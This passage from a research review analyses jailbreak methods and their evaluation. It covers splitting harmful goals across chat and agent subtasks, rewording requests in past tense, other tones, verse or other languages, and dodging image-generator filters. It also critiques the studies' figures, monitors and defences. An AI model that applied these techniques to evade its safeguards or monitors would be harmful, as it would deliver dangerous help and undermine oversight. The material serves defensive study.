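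Division therefore differs from an ordinary failure to refuse, because each question may contain no sign of harm. Making the model stricter about each question would mostly hurt honest users, and making it better at detecting harm would not help much.

Measuring the risk is also harder than for other jailbreaks. An attacker who divides a goal needs some other way to put the answers together, and might have managed without the guarded model at all. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker has a weaker model without safeguards, which divides the task and combines the answers. They measure what the guarded model adds:

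$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T).$$

Here r is the share of the harmful tasks T that the attacker completes correctly, first with the guarded model's help and then with the weak model alone. The tasks have to be harmful enough for guarded models to refuse and too hard for the weak model, or the difference will be small whatever the guarded model does. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept only 50 on biology, all multiple-choice. They identified the correct answers by agreement between three strong models.

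GPT-5 refused nearly all of these questions when asked directly, so it answered only 1.3% correctly. Dividing the questions raised the rate to 45.3%, or to 50.6% with a better-trained program for dividing them. The best of the four other jailbreaks reached 18.7%. On models that refused less, division lost its advantage over the other jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.7% when asked directly and about 80% with division, but up to 88.7% with other jailbreaks. Division seems to help most against models that are good at recognising a harmful request when it is presented whole.

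The rise from 1.3% overstates what an attacker gains, because refusals count as wrong answers and guessing on a multiple-choice test would score much higher. The weak model's score, which was close to guessing, is the fairer baseline. Still, a further test supports the idea that dividing questions works by avoiding refusals. Dividing questions that the guarded model was willing to answer directly made the results worse, so the gain doesn't come from just asking more questions.

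Splitting a harmful task into parts can be more dangerous with agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, because an agent can combine the parts through its actions. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, point to a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers split their operation into subtasks for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The researchers wrote 253 harmful tasks for agents in a simulated workplace, including data theft and financial crime. They gave each task to seven agents, first whole and then split into an average of about six subtasks. They cleared the agent's conversation after each subtask but kept the changes it had made to files and databases.

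Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks, but refused at any point in only 5.5% to 16.6% of the divided ones. The share of tasks an agent fully completed rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. These success rates are more trustworthy than most in jailbreak research because about three quarters of the checks tested for a definite result, such as a changed database row, and didn't depend on a model's judgement.

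The cause of the rise is less clear. Subtasks are easier than whole tasks, so some of the gain may reflect ability and not just fewer refusals. The program that divided the tasks could also hide a harmful detail from the step that used it, so the test may have measured concealment as well as division. Three guard models (classifiers for harmful text) labelled about 97% of the subtasks harmless when each was classified separately. Kothamasu and colleagues count this as evidence that the subtasks really were harmless, but a guard model would give the same label to a subtask that hid its purpose well.

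### Detecting a divided goal

Brown and colleagues tested whether a detector could recognise the pieces of a divided biology question. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. A standard guard model had an AUC of 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of both attacks raised these to 0.76 and 0.89, respectively.

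They then tried judging users instead of single messages. The system kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages and had a model evaluate them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small trained guard. Large numbers of unrelated harmless messages still caused many more false alarms.

In 2026, Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, and the monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on divided goals. This is consistent with the weaker results of Brown and colleagues, because their detector had to work from messages scattered over separate chats, while the monitors in the later study could read one continuous transcript containing all the pieces. A language model also wrote the agents' replies and simulated the results of their tools, so real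 transcripts may be messier.

A high AUC can also hide bad timing. Pramod and colleagues mark the point E where the agent first commits to something harmful, and the point O where it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first warning, at message t*, satisfies

$$E \le t^{*} \le O.$$

In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A warning at message 1 would interrupt work that still looked innocent, and one at message 71 would come after the data had been sent. By this measure, all 17 set-ups did poorly on divided goals, even though the acceptable window was typically ten messages long.

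False alarms would also be a problem in practice. Pramod and colleagues measure how many attacks a monitor catches when it is allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor at that limit that caught every attack would still raise about 1,000 false alarms for each one.

Monitoring users also depends on knowing which messages come from the same person. Brown and colleagues assume that a provider can link them, but Kothamasu and colleagues note that an attacker may open several accounts or put each question to a different company's model. In the second case, no single provider receives all the questions.

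## Disguised wording in chat models, tested by changing only the style of a request

With lexical camouflage, the user keeps the whole request in one message and changes only the wording, instead of dividing the goal across several messages. This works when the model understands the new wording well enough to answer, but its safeguards don't detect that the request is harmful. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) treats understanding a request and detecting harm as separate abilities, since a model can decode a disguised request correctly and still fail to flag it.

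The easiest disguise is euphemism, where the user replaces an alarming word with a milder one. Changing the tense or tone means rewriting a sentence. Putting the request into verse takes some skill or a language model, and putting it into another language takes a translator unless the user speaks that language. An encoding replaces the letters, so nobody can read the message at sight. Giarrusso and colleagues put altered spelling and complete rewording in the same family because both move a request away from the text that safety training covered, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation.

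To measure the effect of wording, researchers have to change a request's style without changing its content, which is harder than it sounds.

### Past and future tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 versions of each. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests and 57% after a single rewording, which is the fairer comparison. The figure rose to 88% when an answer to any of the 20 versions counted. That was with GPT-4 as the judge, and the figure was 65% with a Llama judge.

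Questions about the future worked less well than questions about the past. They succeeded on 61% of requests with GPT-4o but only 5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the past tense succeeded on 53%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat history as harmless and speculation as riskier, or that safety training may have included more requests about future or hypothetical events.

Another possibility is that tense changes the request itself. Asking how people did something is not quite asking for help doing it, and an answer about the future may contain fewer usable facts than one about the past. With OpenAI's o1 models, the past-tense attack still succeeded about 80% of the time, but some of the answers gave general information about writing a harmful article instead of the article itself, which would be less useful to an attacker.

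Said and Sani still found the effect in late 2025, in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025). They wrote 60 requests about harms familiar in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and election interference. They phrased each request in four time frames, in both English and Hausa, and sent all 480 versions to three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies and agreed with human experts on 86.7% of a sample of 270. The table gives the share of unsafe replies for three of the time frames in English and two in Hausa.

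| Model | English, present | English, past | English, future | Hausa, present | Hausa, past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 83.3% | 36.7% | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% | 51.7% | 78.3% |

Across both languages, the past tense raised the unsafe share from 60.0% to 84.4%, and the future tense lowered it to 42.8%. The rise is too large to be chance, but the 60% baseline suggests that many of the requests were borderline. Some were about cheating in exams or tampering with electricity meters, and a teacher or journalist might well ask how people used to do these things. The study therefore shows that tense still affects what models will discuss, but it is weaker evidence that changing the tense elicits seriously dangerous help. It also doesn't cover the chat models released since. *PAST2HARM*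 (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports that past-tense rewording also works on image generators.

### Eleven tones of voice

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, tested tone on 16 models, mostly open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families but also GPT-4o mini and Grok 4. They sampled 512 harmful prompts from three collections and put each into 11 tones, including polite, flattering, fearful and threatening. They made one version with fixed templates and another by having GPT-4.1 rewrite the prompt freely. GPT-4.1 also judged the replies, and its labels matched human annotators' labels on 92.5% of a sample of 400.

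The paper's headline result is a rise of up to 57 percentage points. It comes from Llama 3.2 3B, whose success rate on HarmBench requests went from 7.0% with the original wording to 64.5% with the free rewrites. But this second figure apparently counts a request as a success if any of its 11 versions worked. The paper doesn't say so outright, but the rates for individual tones are far too low for the figure to be an average. These are the averages over the 16 models, calculated from the paper's results:

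| Collection | Original wording | Free rewrites, all tones combined | Best single tone | Rewrites restated neutrally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail (156 prompts) | 4.9% | 28.8% | 6.9% | 7.6% |
| JailbreakHub (156 prompts) | 32.1% | 48.7% | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| HarmBench (200 prompts) | 10.4% | 36.1% | 13.8% | 11.0% |

On HarmBench, the curious, fearful and compassionate tones did better than the original wording, and the other eight did worse. On JailbreakHub, all 11 did worse, perhaps because rewriting removed whatever had made those prompts effective. The rates for single tones may combine results from templates and free rewrites. If so, the free rewrites alone would do somewhat better than the table suggests.

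The fearful tone shows how small individual effects can produce a large combined rate. It succeeded on 13.2% of HarmBench requests, compared with 10.4% for the original wording. Requests that had originally failed made up 9.7 of those 13.2 percentage points, so only 3.5 points came from requests that had also succeeded in their original wording. The fearful tone therefore got answers to some requests that the models had refused, but lost about two thirds of the answers they had previously given. Any rewording might change which requests succeed in this way, and trying 11 rewordings gives each request 11 chances. A fair control would be 11 neutral paraphrases of each request, which Panda and Rai did not test.

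Their results do support the narrower claim that fearful, curious and compassionate versions consistently work better than hostile ones. Models may have learned to associate the more successful tones with people who deserve help, as Panda and Rai suggest.

### Requests rewritten as poems

The evidence for verse is stronger because each version of a request got only one try. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, took 1,200 harmful prompts from an MLCommons benchmark and had DeepSeek-R1 turn them into poems. They sent both versions to 25 models from nine companies. Three open-weight models judged the replies by majority vote, and people checked a sample. The average success rate rose from 8.08% for prose to 43.07% for verse, but it varied enormously between models:

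| Model | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 Max | 2.9% | 55.4% |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to poems than to prose, so the attack is not universal, although the paper's title calls it that. Bisconti and colleagues also wrote 20 poems by hand, which succeeded 62% of the time. They report no results for the same 20 requests in prose, so it is unclear how much of that rate comes from the verse.

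All three judges were also among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the poems. This could bias the rates, though probably not enough to explain a fivefold rise. A more serious doubt is whether only the style changed. In a follow-up study, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) also had DeepSeek-R1 turn the MLCommons prompts into verse, and they print their instruction. Besides verse, it required the model to emphasise the harm and ask for practical guidance, which the original prompt may not have done. Bisconti and colleagues say their own instruction ruled out making requests more harmful, but if it was similar to the follow-up's, some of their poems may still have contained requests that went further than the prose originals.

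The follow-up study tested which part of a poem matters. On Qwen3-14B, poems succeeded 46.92% of the time and prose 10.44%. The researchers took 30 poems paired with prose prompts and added or removed one poetic device at a time. Removing the rhyme turned five of the 30 poems from successes into refusals, and adding rhyme to the prose turned seven refusals into unsafe answers. To make those seven prompts rhyme, however, the researchers had replaced alarming words with milder synonyms, and this caused the change rather than the rhyme itself.

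The researchers then tested vocabulary directly by putting the explicit terms back into the poems and taking them out of the prose. This changed how the model responded, whereas swapping fairly neutral words did not. So part of poetry's apparent effect comes from euphemism. Euphemism may not explain all of it, since they found no single device that was necessary or sufficient, and 30 pairs from one mid-sized model are not enough to be sure.

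### Other languages

Translation was once one of the most effective disguises. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), cites a success rate of 79% on GPT-4 for languages with little training text, versus under 15% for widely used languages. *Minionese* (2026) cites a 2024 study that introduced the MultiJail collection and found unsafe answers about three times as common in languages with little training text.

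More recent tests don't always find such a gap. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 1,235 harmful tasks about national security and public safety, in both English and Korean. The answers were generally less harmful in Korean.

The models may not be better at recognising danger in Korean. Most of the tasks came with a jailbreak technique, and a technique written for English may work less well in translation. When Lee and colleagues removed the techniques and made the requests directly, the advantage of Korean shrank for closed models and reversed for open-weight ones. Korean also has far more training text than many languages.

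Said and Sani got mixed results in Hausa. GPT-5.1 was much less safe in Hausa than in English, but only for the kinds of requests it often refused in English. Its share of unsafe responses rose from 38.3% to 70.0% for present-tense requests, but hardly changed for past-tense requests, where it was already above 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 was somewhat safer in Hausa. Said and Sani suggest that it refuses more when its reading of a message is uncertain, which would also affect Hausa speakers with harmless questions.

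Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Obscure but Effective*, report success rates of nearly 100% on six models using prompts in classical Chinese. However, a search program refined each prompt, so this was not a low-effort attack.

### Encodings and more capable models

Encodings are a borderline case of an attack in ordinary language, because the message isn't readable and the user needs a tool or a table to write it and perhaps to read the reply. Mustafa and colleagues nevertheless group encodings with misspellings as something an untrained user could try.

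Common encodings now rarely work against the strongest models. In 2023, GPT-4 answered about a third of Wei and colleagues' encoded requests. In Franco's 2026 tests, six fixed transformations, including an encoding and a set of character ciphers, almost always failed.

This happened even though models became better at reading encoded text. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. A model can't usefully answer a message it can't read, so more disguises can work on a more capable model. But a more capable model may also recognise the harmful request underneath. Whether it then refuses depends on whether it was trained to judge the decoded meaning. Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions, so their study tested only whether models could read the encoded text.

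Bisconti and colleagues argue that smaller models more often refuse harmful requests written as poems, possibly because they can't work out the metaphors. This fits the GPT-5 family, where the poems' success rate rises from 1.5% for nano to 3.7% for mini and 6.1% for the full model. But in their data for other families, the larger models were more resistant. Poems succeeded on 23.3% of prompts with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b but only 8.9% with the larger gpt-oss-120b, and they succeeded less often with Qwen3 Max than with the smaller Qwen3-32B. Success rates differ much more between companies than between model sizes, which suggests that safety training matters more than size.

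Franco concludes that the remaining weakness is "contextual, not lexical", because persuasive framing worked where encodings failed. This is a reasonable reading of his results, but he didn't test verse or changes of tense. A euphemism is also a lexical change, but unlike an encoding, it leaves a normal sentence for the model to interpret.

### Are keyword filters to blame?

In most of the experiments here, disguised wording got past refusals the chat models had learned in training. Panda and Rai ran open-weight models themselves, as did Sorokoletova and colleagues, and neither set-up shows any sign of a separate filter. Mustafa and colleagues attribute the success of disguised wording to the input check, which may be little more than a list of forbidden words. Such a list would miss a euphemism, but that can't explain most of these results.

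The o1 models are an exception because OpenAI had put an input filter in front of them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the filter blocked 78% of present-tense requests on average but only 27% of past-tense ones. The change of tense therefore got past both the filter and the model's training. The researchers had no access to the filter, so it may have been a classifier rather than a word list.

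Still, the keyword explanation is partly right, because a model can learn to react to particular words much as a filter does. The vocabulary test on Qwen3-14B suggests this, and so does the 2024 tense study, where rewording worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think such requests contain more conspicuous words, which remain in the sentence when its tense changes.

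If so, the models have generalised too narrowly from their safety examples, and a longer word list would not help much. Sorokoletova and colleagues also found that Qwen3-14B distinguishes poems from prose internally, but that this does little to help it refuse. A simple classifier could tell the two formats apart with 98.5% accuracy from the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly it draws on each part of the prompt. Within each format, similar classifiers were right only about two thirds of the time when predicting whether the reply would be safe.

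### Training on disguised requests and restating them neutrally

The obvious remedy is to add disguised requests to the safety training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary conversation. They then tested the model on 50 other harmful requests. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, the past-tense attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, while the share of borderline but harmless requests the model refused rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack stopped working, but the model refused 22% of these harmless requests. At 30%, it refused 61% of them.

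A developer can therefore repair a known gap fairly easily, if the proportion is right. But the researchers tested only past-tense requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model also became better at resisting requests written in verse or in a different tone. If it didn't, developers would have to find and repair the gap for each disguise separately.

Panda and Rai tried a defence that doesn't require retraining. Before a request reaches the chat model, GPT-4.1 restates it in neutral language. On HarmBench, this lowered the average success rate of the free rewrites from 36.1% to 11.0%, close to the 10.4% for the original wording. The rate fell from 63.0% to 14.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 28.5% to 5.5% for Grok 4.

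Panda and Rai take these drops as evidence that style had caused the successes. The JailbreakHub results make this less certain, because the restated requests succeeded only 5.7% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the original wording. The restatement must therefore have removed more than the tone. Panda and Rai also don't say whether the restated rate counts all 11 versions of each request or only one. If it counts only one, some of the drop comes from giving the attacker fewer tries.

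The study didn't measure how restatement affects harmless messages or how well it works against attackers who adapt to it. Restatement also adds a call to a second model for every message, and the tone it removes can matter. If someone writes in fear because they are in danger, a neutral version of their question may hide that danger from the chat model.

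## Small changes of description in image generators, tested on four commercial systems in 2026

A disguised request to a chat model has to keep its original meaning to get the wanted answer, whereas one to an image generator only has to produce a picture that looks right. For example, if a company banned pictures of dogs, a user could ask for a wolf cub on a lead. The picture might pass for a dog even though the prompt describes another animal. Even a filter that correctly interprets a subtle semantic edit like this may detect nothing forbidden in the prompt.

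Checking the finished picture should work better, because the picture has to show the forbidden content, but some legitimate pictures look similar. Museums show nudes, medical textbooks show naked bodies and injuries, and fashion photographs show a lot of skin. A filter strict enough to block everything close to pornography would block these too, so companies allow some borderline pictures, and users can aim for those.

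### From Stable Diffusion's filter to Perception-Guided Jailbreak

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, examined the filter that came with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. The filter ignored the prompt and checked only the picture. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and phrases into vectors (lists of numbers), so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar ones. It compared the picture's vector **v** with 17 stored vectors, each standing for a forbidden concept, and blocked the picture if for any concept i

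$$\cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{c}_i) > t_i.$$

The cosine measures how similar the two vectors are, and t is the threshold for that concept.

The developers had published the vectors but not the concepts. Rando and colleagues ran lists of likely words through CLIP until the results matched, and recovered 15 concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 were sexual, and the filter didn't check for violence, so gory pictures passed without any disguise.

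Sexual pictures could also pass if the prompt added enough unrelated detail. The vector describes the whole picture, so extra objects move it away from the forbidden concept even though the nude figure is still there. One such prompt got past the filter about half the time. The filter also wrongly blocked some harmless pictures. It blocked eight of 15 results for a photograph of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or an unnamed person.

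A year later, *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for ways past such filters. The program replaces forbidden words with invented strings that the generator still interprets as intended, and it learns from each refusal. It got past six filters on Stable Diffusion 96% of the time on average, and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 filter 57% of the time. This isn't a prompt-level attack, because the strings look like gibberish and finding them takes software.

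SneakyPrompt's success rate depends heavily on the test. Yang and colleagues report 100% against Stable Diffusion's built-in filter. *PLA* (2025), which introduced a rival automated attack, tested SneakyPrompt against the same filter, but with different prompts and an added list of forbidden words. In that test, SneakyPrompt succeeded on only 45% of prompts, even with four images for each.

Perception-Guided Jailbreak went back to readable prompts. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, had a language model replace each unsafe word δ with a phrase θ for something that looks alike but means something else:

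$$\text{Sim}(P(\delta), P(\theta)) \approx 1, \qquad \text{Sim}(S(\delta), S(\theta)) \ll 1.$$

P stands for how a thing looks to people, S for what the words mean, and 1 is the highest possible similarity. The formula only states the aim, and the method calculates neither quantity. The language model proposes phrases based on what it has learned about how things look. This takes about five and a half seconds per prompt and needs no access to the generator. A company can't easily ban the new phrases, because they have ordinary uses.

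The attack succeeded on 91.5% of 100 prompts, averaged over six generators. But Huang and colleagues counted a success whenever the prompt got past the filter, whatever the picture showed. One of the six, the open model SDXL, accepted every prompt from all five attacks in the comparison, so this attack's perfect score there does not show that it works better than the others. In a larger test with 1,000 prompts, sexual prompts succeeded 57.0% of the time with DALL·E 2 and 60.5% with DALL·E 3, while success rates for the other four subjects ranged from 78.0% to 99.5%.

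If people can't tell the new picture from a harmless one, it isn't clear why the picture counts as harmful. Some of the rewritten prompts in the paper describe ordinary scenes, and a viewer who hadn't read the original might see no crime in them. The same doubt applies to a test in which GPT-4o checked the prompts for harmful content. It missed 12.2% of the originals and 43.8% of the rewritten versions. Huang and colleagues conclude that even powerful language models overlook disguised harm, but some of the rewritten prompts may have become harmless, in which case GPT-4o was right to pass them.

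### Five strategies, 150 attempts each

In April 2026, Mustafa and colleagues published counts for five kinds of image prompt, of which they had given only examples in 2025. They call the art prompts artistic reframing, the teaching prompts pseudo-educational framing, and the material prompts material substitution. The other two kinds are lifestyle aesthetics, which surrounds the sensitive element with a long description of fashion or a subculture, and ambiguous action, which gives an innocent reason for something threatening.

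They made 150 attempts with each strategy on each of four commercial systems. These are the shares they counted as successful:

| Strategy | Gemini | Sora | Grok | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material substitution | 71.33% | 74.00% | 73.67% | 69.33% |
| Artistic reframing | 62.00% | 66.67% | 69.33% | 59.67% |
| Ambiguous action | 59.33% | 62.33% | 63.00% | 58.67% |
| Pseudo-educational framing | 50.00% | 54.67% | 56.67% | 52.00% |
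| Lifestyle aesthetics | 50.67% | 49.33% | 54.00% | 51.33% |

Material substitution worked best on every system, 18 to 25 percentage points ahead of lifestyle aesthetics. With 150 attempts, each rate has a margin of error of seven or eight points, so chance is unlikely to explain that gap. The systems differed less from one another. The largest difference on any one strategy was just under ten points, between Grok and Qwen on artistic reframing, and it could be due to chance.

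These margins are correct only if the attempts were independent, which they may not be. The paper mentions "various prompts" but doesn't say how many. If the researchers sent ten prompts 15 times each, the results would mostly depend on how well those ten prompts worked, and the real margins would be much wider.

Like the 2025 tests of chat models, the study has no control. Mustafa and colleagues write that the systems typically block direct requests, but they don't report a rate for direct requests on the same subjects.

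### Problems in the printed figures

Four of the 20 rates can't come from 150 attempts that each either succeed or fail, because every such rate has to be a multiple of two thirds of a percentage point. Sora's 62.33% for ambiguous action would need 93.5 successes. Grok's 73.67% and 63.00% and Qwen's 59.67% would also need a fractional number of successes.

All four fall exactly halfway between two possible counts. This would happen if two people had judged the pictures and the paper gave their average, or if some tests had 300 attempts, but the paper mentions neither. Half a success changes a rate by only a third of a percentage point, so the ranking of the strategies stays the same. The mismatch matters more because it suggests that the description of the method is incomplete.

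The paper also doesn't identify the systems clearly enough for anyone to repeat the test on them. The text lists Gemini, Qwen 2, Sora and Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the tables add Grok and give Stable Diffusion's version as 1.5. For Qwen, the paper cites a report on a model that interprets images but doesn't generate them. Sora is OpenAI's video generator, and the paper doesn't say which version the researchers tested or whether they judged videos or stills.

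The Stable Diffusion results have a different error. The researchers measured each strategy against three picture checkers: the built-in filter, one called Q16 and one called MHSC. They then printed an average of the three. For their own strategies, the printed averages don't follow from the columns beside them. These are the ASR-4 figures, which count a prompt as successful if at least one of four pictures is:

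| Strategy | Printed average | Average of the three columns |
|---|---|---|
| Material substitution | 71.50% | 71.64% |
| Artistic reframing | 50.25% | 53.58% |
| Ambiguous action | 48.05% | 52.96% |
| Pseudo-educational framing | 47.91% | 51.97% |
| Lifestyle aesthetics | 35.54% | 45.53% |

Every printed average is too low, so the error makes the paper's argument look weaker than it is. Correcting the figures moves lifestyle aesthetics above the automated attack SneakyPrompt, which averaged 37.89%. It also moves artistic reframing, ambiguous action and pseudo-educational framing above Ring-A-Bell, another automated attack, which averaged 50.53%.

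### Simple prompts compared with optimised attacks

Mustafa and colleagues compare these results with those of six automated attacks, the best of which averages 86.56%. They conclude that optimised attacks remain stronger but that simple prompts come close enough to be worrying. This is plausible, but the comparison is less rigorous than it appears.

All six rows for the automated attacks are identical to the nudity results in *PLA*, so the researchers evidently copied them. *PLA* had used 100 prompts about nudity from I2P, a public collection of prompts for testing image generators. Mustafa and colleagues chose their own prompts from the same collection, included violence as well as nudity, and rewrote them by hand, so the copied rates and their own come from different prompts.

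*PLA* also has a higher result than the 86.56%. The attack trains a language model to write prompts, adjusting it so that the resulting pictures come closer to the forbidden description and to a picture of the same subject from a generator without safeguards. It has two versions, which start from different language models. The stronger one averaged 91.45% on the same test, but Mustafa and colleagues left it out. Material substitution is therefore about 20 points behind the best automated attack, rather than 15.

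The test also included violence, but Rando and colleagues had found that Stable Diffusion's built-in filter does not check for it, so a threatening picture needs no disguise to pass. Ambiguous action scored 62.71% against that filter, but part of this rate may reflect how often the generator drew a threatening scene, whatever the wording.

Deciding whether a picture is forbidden also requires a separate check, because the checker that let it through has already classified it as safe. Mustafa and colleagues say they relied on existing safety checkers and "qualitative inspection", but they don't say how they combined the two or who did the inspecting.

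The order seems to reverse on commercial systems, with the simple strategies ahead of *PLA*. On DALL·E 3, *PLA*'s two versions succeeded on 45% and 38% of nudity prompts, as judged by six people. The simple strategies succeeded 49% to 74% of the time on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen. Automated attacks may well lose more effectiveness than plain sentences do against an unfamiliar filter. But the systems, prompts and judges all differed, and the DALL·E 3 test used only 20 prompts.

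The commercial success rates are also surprisingly high compared with the paper's results for Stable Diffusion. Lifestyle aesthetics succeeded with only about 16% of single pictures on Stable Diffusion, but with about half of the attempts on commercial systems, which have more layers of moderation. Newer generators follow long descriptions more faithfully, so they may be more likely to draw the sensitive element. Perhaps each attempt produced several pictures, or the researchers used a looser standard when they judged by eye. The paper doesn't give enough detail to choose between these explanations.

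### How much a second try helps

The paper gives success rates for one picture and for four, which makes it possible to see whether luck or the prompt decides the outcome. Against the built-in filter, material substitution succeeded with 59.15% of single pictures. If every picture had that chance independently of the others, the rate for four would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.5915)^4 \approx 0.97.$$

The reported rate is 73.55%, so pictures from the same prompt must tend to succeed or fail together. If both figures describe the same prompts, about a quarter of the prompts failed all four times, and the rest succeeded with roughly 80% of their pictures (59.15 divided by 73.55). Rewriting a prompt that fails the first time would probably help more than submitting it again.

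Lifestyle aesthetics behaves quite differently, and extra tries clearly matter because a single picture seldom succeeds. Its rate against the same filter rises from 17.89% for one picture to 57.58% for four. If each picture had the same independent chance of success, the rate for four would be 54.5%, and differences between prompts should lower it. The reported rate is therefore slightly too high. Luck could explain the three-point gap if the number of prompts was small, but the paper doesn't give the number.

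### When a picture breaks the rules

Statues of nude women are normal in museums and drawings of pregnant bodies are normal in clinics, so an image generator that produces either may be working as its developer intends. The success rates depend on which images the researchers counted as unacceptable, and companies differ on what they allow.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans sexually explicit content, such as content made for pornography or sexual gratification, but allows for exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* rule out graphic sexual acts, sexual body parts shown "in an explicit manner", and gratuitous violence such as excessive gore, and add that context matters. A nude statue or a tense scene in which nobody is hurt doesn't clearly violate these rules, so some of Gemini's 71% for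 material substitution and 59% for ambiguous action may well be pictures that Google permits.

Grok's rules are stricter for real people than for invented ones. In January 2026, its developer xAI stopped it from making sexualised images of real people, after criticism that it let users victimise women and children, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The Tatva's *X bans Grok from bikini edits on real people* reported Elon Musk as saying that Grok could still show limited nudity of imaginary adults, much as R-rated films do, if the user had turned on the adult-content setting. The company now publishes its rules as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). A clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* forbids undressing real people or altering their likeness to show them in a sexual context.

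An image of a nude but invented figure could therefore be within Grok's rules and still count as a successful attack in the study. Applying one standard to every system makes the most permissive one look the most vulnerable, which may be why Grok had the highest success rate for four of the five strategies. However, the differences between systems are small enough to be due to chance.

OpenAI's position lies somewhere between the two. The *Sora System Card* (2024) prohibits explicit sexual content but says artists need more flexibility in some sensitive areas than ChatGPT would give them. It says that preventing every picture that could be a problem in some context is neither practical nor advisable. A protest scene, for example, can be part of a film or can mislead people if someone presents it as news. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, which explains the reasoning behind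 OpenAI's image rules, similarly argues that a complete ban on hate symbols would also remove them from educational and cultural pictures, so OpenAI tries to detect harmful uses instead.

Rules like these often depend on a picture's purpose, which the picture itself doesn't show. The same realistic sculpture could illustrate an essay on art or serve as pornography. Automated checkers have to infer purpose from appearance, and their results differ.

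Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, ran three public nudity classifiers on 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored. The classifiers flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% as unsafe. All three agreed on only 60 of these works, calling 55 safe and five unsafe. They flagged between 7.4% and 35.8% of 3,173 nudes from the art website WikiArt. The classifier that flagged the fewest artworks also missed more than a quarter of a set of pornographic pictures, so it was more lenient in general and not better at recognising art.

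Riccio and colleagues assume that no artistic nude should count as unsafe, which some platforms would dispute. Their results still matter for the Stable Diffusion tests, because classifiers disagree most about images that imitate art. The success rate of artistic reframing therefore depends heavily on which checker the researchers use. It succeeded on 63% of prompts against the built-in filter and on 44% against MHSC.

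The clearest case is a sexualised picture of an identifiable woman who hasn't agreed to it, which harms her whether it looks like a photograph or an oil painting. Companies also have firmer rules about real people. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) forbids editing pictures of any real person without their explicit consent. Some prompts in the 2026 study depict a named person and others an invented figure, but the rates combine them. Separate rates would have shown how often the systems broke a rule that leaves little room for interpretation.

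Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*, use a stricter definition of success in their tests of an automated attack. For an original prompt that gives picture I and a rewritten one that gives picture I*, the score is

$$f = \mathbb{1}[E(I^{*}) \ge \tau] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{sim}(I, I^{*}) \ge \rho].$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first condition is that a classifier E rates the new picture as harmful enough, so a harmless look-alike fails it. The second is that the new picture resembles the original, so an unrelated offensive picture fails it.

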